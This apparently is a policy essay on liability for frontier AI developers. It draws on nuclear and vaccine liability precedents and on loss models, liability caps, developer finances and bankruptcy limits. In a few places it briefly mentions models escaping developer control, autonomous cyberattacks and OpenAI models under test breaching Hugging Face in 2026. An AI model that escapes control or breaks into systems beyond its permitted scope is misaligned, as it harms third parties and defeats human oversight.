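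Later research pointed towards a smaller risk or none. In 2006 Ray and colleagues found no increase in brain illness after the vaccine in the medical records of about two million American children. The same year Berkovic and colleagues tested 14 people whose families or doctors had blamed the vaccine for their brain damage. Eleven carried mutations in a gene linked to severe childhood epilepsy. The vaccine may have triggered their first seizures, but the underlying disease was genetic.

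Congress could act in 1986 before scientists had settled how often vaccines caused lasting injury, because a wrong estimate would be affordable and easy to correct. At one injury per 310,000 doses, 10 million doses would lead to about 32 cases of lasting damage. If each case cost $1 million, the program would need $32 million, or $3.20 a dose. Congress could raise the tax if the true rate turned out to be ten times higher and the fund ran short, or lower it if the rate was zero and a surplus built up. Officials could also count petitions and lawsuits each year, regardless of what had caused the injuries.

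Some AI harms could work the same way. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, calculates expected losses by multiplying the cost of an incident by its probability per unit of use and by the amount of use. Incident data are scarce but growing, and an insurer can estimate costs from similar failures that did not involve AI, such as ordinary copyright disputes. Probability is harder to estimate because systems differ from one another and change so quickly that tables of past losses soon go out of date. An insurer that misjudges the probability can correct its premiums at the next renewal, unless a single failure bankrupts it first.

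### What the thresholds in AI bills measure

The harm figures in several AI bills are minimum thresholds, not estimates of the worst case. The federal FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* adds that the incident must be of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. Other bills set the threshold at 100 deaths.

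These thresholds are the minimum harm an event must cause to count, so an incident qualifies whether it destroys $1.1 billion of property or $10 trillion. The 50-death threshold does not come from an estimate of how many people an AI system could kill.

If Congress used the $1 billion property-damage threshold as a liability cap, any incident that met the threshold would use up or exceed the cap. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that Price-Anderson's liability cap does not reduce the harm an accident can do.

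The FRONTIER Act would nonetheless require licensed private assessors to estimate a model's catastrophic risk to judge whether the developer had done enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The threshold specifies which disasters to consider but not how much weight to give them.

### Attempts to model AI losses

Most published dollar figures for AI disasters concern cyberattacks, because researchers can base their estimates on past attacks. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, studied worms that spread by themselves and destroy or encrypt data. They estimate that the two best-known cases, both in 2017, caused about $1 billion (WannaCry) and $10 billion (NotPetya) in damage. WannaCry stopped after seven hours because its code happened to contain a kill switch, and NotPetya's makers had aimed it at Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti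 estimate that either worm could have caused about $100 billion in damage with modest changes.

Halstead and Righetti then asked what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write, within three months, the rare and powerful attack code that such worms need. Expected damage from the first major worm rose by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. In a separate survey, cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records put total expected damage from worms in the tens of billions of dollars. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, and Halstead and Righetti treat the results as order-of-magnitude estimates. Their median expert expected AI to give hackers this ability in 2031, a date they now consider conservative.

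The $100 billion figure is the nearest thing to a published worst case, but it describes worse versions of two past attacks, not the most harm AI could do. Another GovAI study, *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, considers grid attacks costing $10 billion and $100 billion. It concludes that an AI system able to help low-skilled attackers cause the larger loss would probably pose more serious risks elsewhere.

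Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried a more general method. They built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing to espionage, and multiplied four estimates for each:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 200 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, 2 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $10 million. The expected annual loss is $200 million. If the true value of each of the four factors is 50 percent above its estimate, the errors multiply and the expected loss is about $1 billion.

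For one of the nine risk models, which covers ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would raise each factor. The researchers had language models play the part of experts for the rest, then combined the estimates by running many random simulations. In seven of the nine risk models, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected loss. But where the researchers could compare the two kinds of estimates, the human experts sometimes predicted an increase more than ten times as large as the language models did. In the simulations based on the human estimates, the average loss was also higher than at least three quarters of the outcomes, so a few extreme results accounted for much of it. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

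All of these models begin with a disaster that somebody has already thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the central difficulty. A drug regulator may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but it knows what liver damage is and what it costs. For frontier AI, nobody can list all the events that need a probability. Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet, and the models leave out the third group. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI models under test moved one sort of event from imagined to observed, but a single case gives little idea of how often such breaches will happen or how costly one could be.

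Carpenter and colleagues propose a remedy borrowed from terrorism insurance. Each year the US Treasury sends insurers a detailed description of a hypothetical attack and asks how much they would pay out. One recent scenario described a car bomb in downtown Atlanta that spread radioactive caesium over the northern suburbs, and specified the street corner and wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues would have one team write AI disaster scenarios in similar detail while independent underwriters estimated the cost and likelihood of each, over many rounds. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) has since urged the federal government to run the exercise for the most severe AI risks.

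The idea is practical and could give Congress roughly what it had in 1957. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers estimate the loss if the bomb goes off, without estimating how likely that is. Underwriters could add probabilities for AI scenarios, but Carpenter and colleagues concede that there would be no way to check their estimates without a real catastrophe. The scenario writers also have no equivalent of a reactor's known stock of radioactive material to help them judge when they have reached the worst case.

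A loss can be very large and still be estimated. Lloyd's, in its *human pandemic scenario*, put the global economic cost of a pandemic at between $7.3 trillion and $41.7 trillion over five years, with a weighted average of $13.6 trillion. It multiplied that average by the probability of a pandemic in the period to get an expected loss of $396 billion, which implies a probability of about 3 percent. Past pandemics gave the modelers a basis for estimating both the cost and the probability, and their highest loss estimate is less than six times their lowest.

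With AI the spread is far wider, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk modeling as nascent by the standards of other safety-critical industries. Leung and colleagues call the maximum loss from the failure of a model that many businesses share "unbounded in the limit", because the number of affected customers keeps growing. That overstates the loss in any given year, when a model has a finite number of customers, but an estimate made this year could be badly out of date by the next. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, sensibly recommends calculating the average of the worst losses only where there is a defensible distribution of losses, and otherwise describing severe scenarios without inventing a figure for the tail.

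Anthropic has also warned investors, in the prospectus for its share offering, that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

### Losses that no court could compensate

Some AI researchers think the worst case is human extinction, and a few have given odds. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle 2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the chance "low" and put it at no more than 10 percent within a decade. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*, apparently describing the same remark, gives the odds as more than 10 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in late 2024 that he saw a 10 to 20 percent chance within 30 years. Others are far less worried.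 In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance at 3 percent by 2100, and the median forecaster with a strong track record put it at 0.38 percent.

These estimates are personal judgments covering different periods, so they cannot be averaged into a premium. Even an agreed probability would not help much with liability. American agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million when assessing safety rules. At $10 million each, eight billion lives come to $80 quadrillion, or several centuries of the world's economic output. No defendant could pay that, and no one would be alive to sue. Capping a developer's liability, whether at $1 billion or $1 trillion, therefore does not change its incentive to avoid extinction.

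Extinction also dominates any estimate of expected cost that includes it, while estimates that leave it out are manageable. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of losing $80 quadrillion has an expected cost of $80 billion a year, far more than the expected cost of the worms in Halstead and Righetti's model.

### What a cap would be worth

Economists usually define the subsidy from a liability cap as the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage above the cap. If several accidents are possible, they add up the results.

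For the Brookhaven reactor, $7 billion of damage would exceed the $560 million cap by $6.44 billion. At one chance in a million a year, the subsidy was worth $6,440 a year, less than the $15,000 a year that a reactor of that size paid for its federal indemnity. The experts' guesses ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, which would put the subsidy between $64,400 and $6.44 a year. Even the highest figure was small next to the cost of running a reactor. But the calculation leaves out deaths and injuries, and the subsidy is small only if the odds are really that low. At Planning Research's upper limit of one accident in 500 years, it would have been nearly $13 million a year.

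Both the potential loss and the liability cap are larger today. An accident that cost $200 billion, like Fukushima, would exceed today's cap of about $16.3 billion by about $183.7 billion. If each reactor had a one-in-a-million chance of such an accident per year, the subsidy would be about $184,000 per reactor-year. At one in 100,000, it would be about $1.8 million.

Economists disagree, though within limits, about how large a subsidy nuclear power receives from the cap on its liability. *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1990) estimated it at about $22 million per reactor-year under the rules adopted in 1988. Heyes and Liston-Heyes corrected that calculation in 1998 and got $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000. The highest estimate is about 37 times the lowest, even though reactors had operated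 for decades and a regulator was collecting the data.

Now suppose Congress gave one AI developer the same $16.3 billion cap. Let the yearly chance of a catastrophe be anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in 100, and let the loss be anywhere from $100 billion, the figure for a very bad worm, to $10 trillion, somewhat less than Lloyd's average pandemic. The probabilities are only illustrations. The yearly subsidy would be:

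| Yearly chance | Loss of $100 billion | Loss of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $8.4 million | $998 million |
| 1 in 100 | $837 million | $99.8 billion |

The largest figure is about 12,000 times the smallest. The ratio is more than 10,000 (a hundred times a hundred) because the cap removes a sixth of the smaller loss and hardly any of the larger one. A frontier developer could easily pay a fee based on the first cell, but most could not pay one based on the last.

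The table overstates what the developer would gain. A company with $500 billion of assets could not pay $10 trillion, so the cap could save it at most $483.7 billion. At one chance in 100, that is worth $4.8 billion a year, not $99.8 billion. Victims would bear the other $95 billion with or without the cap, because the company couldn't pay it. For the very largest disasters, removing the cap would do little for victims unless somebody also supplied the money.

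Using a range of losses instead of a single figure does not solve the problem. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) models AI catastrophes with a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large losses are rare but not rare enough to ignore. In the simplest version, the Pareto distribution, ξ (xi) measures how heavy the tail is. When an accident's losses exceed a cap C, the excess averages C × ξ/(1 − ξ). With a $16.3 billion cap, that is $16.3 billion if ξ is 0.5 and about $147 billion if ξ is 0.9. If ξ is 1 or more, the average is infinite. Analysts estimate ξ from records of large losses, and there are almost none for AI.

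Congress could still choose a liability cap for AI, as it chose $560 million in 1957, by asking how much insurers, developers and the Treasury were willing to provide. But it would have little idea how much uncompensated harm it was asking the public to accept.

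## Are AI models thin-margin products that liability could sink?

Even without a liability cap, victims can collect only what a developer can pay. In the nuclear and vaccine bargains, the companies that wanted protection were mostly large and financially healthy, but the product earned them too little to justify the risk of selling it.

### Weak products in strong companies

The combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTP) was very cheap before the lawsuits multiplied. Its price rose from about 12 cents a dose in 1980 to $2.80 by 1984, according to the trade publication Medtech Insight. At a congressional hearing covered by the drug-industry newsletter Pink Sheet, Representative Henry Waxman asked Lederle, one of the manufacturers, why it charged $2.80 for a dose that cost 20 cents to make. Lederle's president, Robert Johnson, replied that the price also had to cover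 expansion, research and liability, and that liability alone took 30 to 40 percent of sales. That is about $1 a dose, or five times the production cost.

Plaintiffs sought far more than that. Alan Hinman, a federal immunization official, calculated that DTP lawsuits in 1984 claimed $1.3 billion, more than 20 times the year's sales, according to Vaxopedia's *About Those Lawsuits That Almost Put Vaccine Manufacturers out of Business* (2019). Sales were therefore under $65 million, and the same number of doses at the 1980 price would have brought in less than $3 million. In *Bruesewitz*, the Supreme Court cited Lederle's much higher estimate that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. Hinman compared one year's claims with the whole market's sales, whereas Lederle was estimating its own liability and had a reason to stress the danger.

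Plaintiffs rarely collect everything they claim, and at its 1984 price of $2.80 a dose the vaccine seems to have covered its costs. After production and liability, Lederle had roughly $1.60 a dose left for expansion, research, overheads and profit. But the cost of liability kept rising, and by the end of 1987 Lederle was adding $5.24 to each dose for lawsuits, nearly twice the 1984 price. Pink Sheet reported that Lederle halved that surcharge in January 1988, when the compensation program took effect. Representative Pete Stark complained that nobody outside the companies could tell whether their profits on vaccines were respectable or outrageous.

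Vaccine makers' margins faced pressures besides lawsuits. Government agencies bought about half of all DTP doses, usually from the lowest bidder, and a report summarized by Pink Sheet blamed this for the industry's lack of interest in developing a safer whooping-cough vaccine. *Vaccine Supply* (Danzon and Pereira, 2011), however, found no significant effect of government purchasing on whether manufacturers left the market. It attributes the departures to high fixed costs combined with competition on price and quality, which leave one or very few producers of each vaccine.

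The drug companies were doing well. Their total research spending grew faster than their sales around 1980, according to figures published by the National Academies, while the share spent on biologics, which include vaccines, generally fell. Lederle belonged to American Cyanamid, a large chemical company that did not depend on vaccines.

The reactor suppliers of 1957 were strong companies too. General Electric and Westinghouse made products ranging from turbines to household appliances, and reactors were a tiny part of their business. Their customers, the electric utilities, had steady revenue, but state commissions set their rates to allow only a modest return on investment. For example, a utility that invested $50 million in a reactor and was allowed a 6 percent return could earn $3 million a year if all went well, but an accident like Brookhaven's worst case could bankrupt it. Even the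 $3 million was uncertain, because nobody yet knew whether nuclear power could compete with coal.

### What AI developers earn and owe

Frontier developers have far larger sales than any vaccine maker had, but their profits differ greatly. The figures below come from *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

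| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $13.5 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Valuation | $1.25 trillion, sought from investors | $1.4 trillion, on the stock market |
| Cash | Expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026 | $146.6 billion at the end of September, including a credit line, plus more than $100 billion raised in November |

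OpenAI has high revenue and no profit. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) puts its quarterly loss at $10.9 billion, a figure that apparently leaves out pay in shares, which uses no cash. Even on that measure, the company spent more than $2 for every dollar of sales. It expects revenue to triple to about $105 billion in 2027 but still expects to use up another $40 billion of cash that year. Sales have recently stalled, with annualized revenue (a month's sales projected over a year) at about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). OpenAI also has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (Radar Digital, 2026) puts its computing commitments at $750 billion through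 2030.

Anthropic is close to breaking even. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's third-quarter loss included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Anthropic's net loss looks far worse, at $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. Most of it comes from convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. The notes became worth more as Anthropic's value rose, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though no money leaves the company. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half of the year,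 when it reported a loss of about $80 billion. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that by late October the company had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion of it.

Google is in a different position because most of its profit comes from advertising. Its parent, Alphabet, reported about $403 billion of revenue and $132 billion of net profit for 2025, and its market value passed $4 trillion in January 2026. Alphabet does not report profit separately for its Gemini models. They could be a financially weak product of a profitable company, as DTP was, and outsiders would find that as hard to determine as Stark did with vaccines.

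The thin-margin test compares expected liability with what a model earns above the cost of supplying it, and Anthropic comes nearest to publishing the figures this requires. In the second quarter of 2026, it took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, its largest expense, which left $6 billion for everything else. At that rate, liability would have to reach about $24 billion a year to use up the margin over computing costs, equivalent to 16 settlements a year the size of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors.

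The claims that frightened vaccine makers were much larger relative to sales. Hinman found that they exceeded sales by a factor of 20. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, so plaintiffs would have to demand more than $1.6 trillion to reach the same ratio.

Anthropic could also pass on ordinary liability costs more easily than vaccine makers could. It could recover $1.5 billion a year by raising prices about 2 percent, if customers kept buying as much, whereas the price of the DTP vaccine rose more than twentyfold in four years. But vaccine makers could impose that increase because parents had few alternatives, while Anthropic's customers can quickly cut their use or switch to a competitor.

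OpenAI is harder to judge because it loses money overall, but its reported totals do not separate the cost of serving current customers from the cost of building future models. If it sells its models for less than they cost to supply, any liability would add to the loss.

Margins could also shrink. Like vaccine makers, AI developers have high fixed costs and compete on price. Between the second and third quarters, new model prices and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million, and its adjusted operating margin fell from 19 to 15 percent. Nolan attributes most of the margin decline to expensive short-term computing, which Anthropic plans to replace. If competition eventually pushed prices down to the cost of running the models, moderate liability could make a frontier model unprofitable, as it could a cheap vaccine.

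### How Anthropic paid $1.5 billion

Anthropic's settlement with authors is the clearest case of an AI developer paying a large liability without insurance. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, which needs no permission from the copyright owner, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled in September for about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, in installments over about two years. US copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 a work for willful infringement, so a jury could in principle have awarded about $72 billion.

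The settlement was larger than Anthropic's revenue for that quarter, $1.38 billion, but the company could afford it because investors had just put in $13 billion. A year later, revenue had grown enough to cover the same amount in about eight days. The $72 billion award would have bankrupted Anthropic in 2025, but today the company could pay it from its cash.

Investors acted as insurers here, but they had not promised to pay claims. They provide money only while they expect future profits to justify it. OpenAI has already reduced its latest funding round to $20 billion and is giving investors more time to commit. A developer that lost a large case while investors were nervous would struggle to raise the money to pay.

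Anthropic could also estimate its exposure from a list of books and the range of damages set by law. A developer sued over an AI-assisted cyberattack would have no comparable list of victims, and their losses could keep growing while the case was in court.

### How bankruptcy limits what victims receive

If a company's wealth is W and it owes damages of L, the most it can pay is the smaller of the two:

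payment = min(W, L)

Bankruptcy therefore already caps liability at W. For Anthropic, W is about $250 billion, counting the cash and credit available in September and the money raised in November, but not subtracting what the company has spent since.

If a faulty model disrupted hospitals in several states and caused $2 billion in losses, Anthropic could pay for all of it with less than 1 percent of its available money. Victims would be fully compensated, and Anthropic would have good reason to prevent another such failure.

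If a loss reached $2 trillion, Anthropic could pay at most $250 billion, or 12.5 cents per dollar of damage, and victims would never receive the other $1.75 trillion.

Using Anthropic's $1.4 trillion stock-market value as W would raise the payment to 70 cents on the dollar, but that money is not in the company's accounts. A valuation is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, and most of it reflects profits investors expect in later years. A disaster that did $2 trillion of damage would probably destroy those expectations and collapse the share price just when Anthropic needed to sell shares. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic, but as shareholders they do not owe its debts and can lose only the value of their stakes.

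Victims would also have to compete with other creditors. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion over roughly the next two decades, nearly all of it on computing. Before the last of those deals, Tully counted $630 billion in contracts, of which Anthropic could not cancel $441 billion, or 70 percent. Mills (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that missing some payments could put the company in default on other agreements and force it to repay debts early.

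If computing suppliers claimed the full $441 billion in bankruptcy and ranked equally with the victims of the $2 trillion disaster, everyone would receive about 10 cents on the dollar. Suppliers would probably claim less, because they could rent the computers to someone else. But lenders with a legal claim on particular assets would take those assets first, leaving less for victims.

The ceiling on payment also weakens the incentive to prevent very large disasters. Suppose a safety measure would reduce the yearly chance of the $2 trillion loss from 2 percent to 1 percent. It would save society an expected $20 billion a year but save Anthropic only $2.5 billion, because the company could never pay more than $250 billion. If the measure cost $5 billion a year, it would be worth buying for society but a bad investment for the company's shareholders. For the $2 billion loss, the same reduction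 in risk is worth $20 million a year to both society and the company.

These sums assume that a company cares only about money it might have to pay. Managers may also want to avoid killing people, losing their jobs or going to prison.

A statutory cap would make the most difference for mid-sized losses. Suppose Congress gave Anthropic a cap of $16.3 billion, the amount that now applies to a reactor accident. The company would still owe the full $2 billion after the hospital failure. After a $100 billion cyberattack, it would owe only $16.3 billion, and victims would lose the other $83.7 billion, which it could otherwise have paid. In the $2 trillion case, most of the damage would go unpaid with or without the cap.

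The largest developers can therefore bear losses of a few billion dollars. Anthropic could now pay tens of billions, but only by spending money it has set aside for computing. Google could pay a similar amount from less than a year's profit. OpenAI could probably pay $2 billion, which is a little over two weeks of its cash use this year, but it would need new investors or loans to pay a much larger judgment. None of the three could pay $2 trillion, which is about 15 times Alphabet's 2025 profit.

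### Smaller and open-weight developers

A smaller developer becomes judgment-proof at a much lower level of damage. A startup with $300 million could pay only 15 percent of the damages from the $2 billion hospital failure. If its models could do as much harm as a larger competitor's, victims would recover less only because a smaller company had built the model.

Open-weight developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download and run it. They usually earn nothing from copies that other people run, and they cannot recall a dangerous copy or stop a user from removing its safeguards. US courts have not settled how far such a developer is responsible for what other people do with a copy. If courts did hold it responsible, it could not raise its price to cover the cost, as Lederle or Anthropic could.

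Free open-weight models come closest to meeting the thin-margin condition. A large company that gives a model away, as Meta and Google have both done, is in much the same position as a drug company with a cheap vaccine. It has enough money to be worth suing, but the product brings in too little direct revenue to justify much risk. If it faced serious liability, it would be sensible for the company to stop publishing weights and keep selling its other products.

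A startup that depends on investors' money has less to lose and might keep publishing. Liability relief would matter most to the survival of small open-weight developers, but they would have the least money to contribute to a compensation fund and little control over their models after release.

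## Has the state defined frontier AI as a public need?

A product that earns too little to cover its liability will disappear unless someone powerful wants to keep it. The government wanted to keep reactors and childhood vaccines, and had promoted both for years before it limited liability for either.

### Why Washington wanted civilian reactors

After the Second World War, the federal government kept a monopoly on reactors and nuclear fuel. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and own reactors under licence, although the government still owned the fuel. Few electric utilities needed a reactor, because American coal was cheap and nobody had shown that nuclear power could compete with it.

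The US government wanted reactors mainly because of the Cold War. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower offered at the United Nations to share peaceful nuclear technology with other countries. Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned the same year that energy-poor countries would turn to the Soviet Union if it won the race for nuclear power. The Soviet Union connected a small reactor to its grid in June 1954, and Britain opened a much larger one in October 1956.

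The Commission tried subsidies first. In January 1955 it offered companies free research in its laboratories and free use of its fuel for up to seven years. It also paid for most of a reactor it built with a private utility at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. Some Democrats in Congress thought this was too slow. In 1956 Senator Albert Gore Sr. and Representative Chet Holifield proposed that the Commission build six large reactors itself, for about $400 million. The Senate passed their bill, but the House narrowly rejected it.

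When reactor companies asked for protection from lawsuits, Congress already wanted nuclear power that the market was not supplying. It could have paid for public plants, but in 1957 it chose to reduce the financial risk of private ones.

### Compulsory vaccination and the duty to compensate

States had required vaccination long before 1986. The Supreme Court upheld compulsory smallpox vaccination in 1905 and vaccination as a condition of attending school in 1922. By the early 1980s all fifty states required some vaccines for school entry. A federal committee advised doctors which vaccines children should have and when, and Congress had helped states buy vaccines since the first polio vaccine in 1955. When the DTP vaccine ran short in late 1984, federal officials advised doctors to postpone older children's doses so babies could have theirs. The shortage meant that states were requiring parents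 to obtain a vaccine that might be unavailable.

Compulsion also gave injured children a claim to compensation from the public. Suppose a disease seriously harms one in 1,000 of the children who catch it, and the vaccine seriously harms one in 300,000. If nearly every other child has been vaccinated, an unvaccinated child might have only a one in 1,000 chance of catching the disease. The child's risk of serious harm from the disease is then one in a million, which is lower than the risk from the vaccine. But the disease would return if many families refused the vaccine for this reason, so the state requires vaccination. The few children whom the vaccine injures are harmed for everyone's benefit, and fairness requires everyone to contribute to their compensation. West Germany's highest civil court accepted a similar argument in 1953, when it held that people injured by compulsory smallpox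 vaccination were entitled to compensation.

This argument supports paying victims, but it does not justify protecting manufacturers. Since 1979, Britain has paid people severely disabled by vaccines, and they can still sue the manufacturer. Congress shielded American manufacturers from most lawsuits because it feared losing the vaccine supply.

People who live near a reactor do not choose its risks either. When residents near two planned nuclear plants in the Carolinas challenged the Price-Anderson cap, a federal district court agreed, partly because the cap left accident victims to bear the burden of a technology that benefited society as a whole. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1978 and upheld the cap.

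No general American law obliges citizens to use a frontier AI model. Someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice has chosen to. An employee whose company requires the use of AI has less choice, as does a business like Hugging Face that another company's model breaks into. But a private company, not the state, has imposed those risks. The ordinary remedy against a company that endangers strangers is a lawsuit, so these cases are a reason to keep developers liable unless victims get something at least as good in exchange.

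The argument would be stronger if people could reach public services only through AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump launched America.gov, an AI-powered entry point to federal services, in September 2026. If an agency closed its offices and phone lines and left an AI system as the only way to claim a pension, anyone harmed by its mistakes would have a claim much like an injured schoolchild's. Even so, the claim would be for compensation from the government that imposed the system.

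### What the government has declared about AI

American officials describe AI in terms similar to Murray's. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) calls AI a foundational technology for defense and prosperity, and American leadership in it a national priority. In July 2025 Trump issued an AI Action Plan to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and lead in international diplomacy. The plan includes nearly a hundred federal actions, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025). Trump's order for the Genesis Mission, a program to use AI in scientific research, describes America as "in a race for global technology dominance" (Federal Register, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). A month later, Trump tied leadership in AI to national and economic security in another order (Federal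 Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

Some members of Congress agree. Senator Ted Cruz told a hearing in September 2025 that the race with China was existential for the American economy, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026). His proposed Sandbox Act would let AI companies ask the government to waive or modify obstructive regulations for two years. Yet Cruz did not suggest that winning the race required relief from lawsuits. He noted that judges were already applying negligence, contract and copyright law to AI, and promised that using AI would not make illegal conduct legal.

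The race with China deserves some weight, because a race was also the main reason for promoting nuclear power. But in the 1950s the government spent public money because hardly anyone would build a reactor otherwise, while AI developers are already building at enormous expense without such help. At the same hearing, Senator Ted Budd credited private companies, working in a free market, with keeping the country ahead. Trump seems to share that view. Fortune (2026) reported that he called off the signing of an AI order in May 2026 because he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead".

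On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The order did not give the technology a new legal status. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the new term covers whatever the law already defines as AI, and that existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress.

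The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six companies signed the same day, looks more like part of a liability bargain. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of safety control: controls on the models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The companies accepted these duties voluntarily. The terms that Mascellino describes do not commit the government to buy anything, guarantee a supply or limit anyone's liability. If developers will make such promises for nothing, Congress has less reason to offer anything in return, though it might have to do so to get promises that a court could enforce.

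### Defense comes closest

The military has gone further than the rest of the government. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum directing defense and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced AI models quickly and to build secure computing facilities to run them, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A month earlier, the Defense Department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks.

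Cyber defense is a second official need. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, Trump promised to work with industry to get the best and most secure technology to defenders quickly. Under the order, developers can voluntarily share their most advanced cyber models with the government to help secure critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists a 30-day deadline for officials to prioritize the security of military and other national security systems.

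These directives show that the government needs advanced AI for defense. They are a weaker commitment than the one behind reactors and vaccines because a president can cancel them without Congress. Trump's June memorandum replaced one by President Joe Biden.

Federal agencies are also minor customers for the largest developers. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even if Anthropic had earned the full amount in the third quarter of 2026, the contract would have supplied about 1 percent of its $17 billion revenue that quarter. By contrast, governments bought about half of all DTP vaccine doses. For civilian work, OpenAI and Anthropic offered federal agencies their models for $1 in August 2025, which suggests that they wanted the government's business more than the government needed their models.

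The condition therefore holds in part for defense, where official policy requires a supply of advanced models, but not for the products that most people and businesses use. The government wants Americans to adopt those products but has not committed to keeping them available.

### Does the government need AI, a company or a particular model?

Congress would have a reason to protect a developer only if the government would otherwise lose something it could not replace. If the government needs only capable AI, any of several developers can provide it. A rival is a useful substitute, however, only if it will sell without a liability shield. General Electric and Westinghouse were rivals in 1957, but both faced the same hazard and wanted the same protection, so Congress could not turn from one to the other. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, already sell without a liability shield.

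The June memorandum makes any single company easier to replace. Trump told agencies to buy from several vendors, and the White House blamed Biden's policy for dangerous dependence on single vendors. Agencies must also adapt the best open-source technology. An agency that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it after the developer closes or stops publishing new models, whereas a stock of vaccine runs out or expires.

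Switching models still takes time. An agency may have built software around one model, tested it and cleared it for secret material. If repeating each step took two months, replacing the model would take six, even with a rival's product already on the market. This delay is a good reason to keep a second supplier ready, which would cost much less than protecting the first supplier from every lawsuit.

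Few public tasks need the best model available. An office that drafts tax letters could use last year's model with little harm. CSIS notes that the government has restricted two of Anthropic's most advanced models through export controls, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the country could not do without them. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a liability shield in September 2026, he added that AI companies "can slow down any time they want to" (Pringle, 2026, *Government will not be 'liability shield' for AI labs amid safety standoff*). Officials did not talk about vaccine makers that way when children were waiting for doses.

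### How one developer could become indispensable

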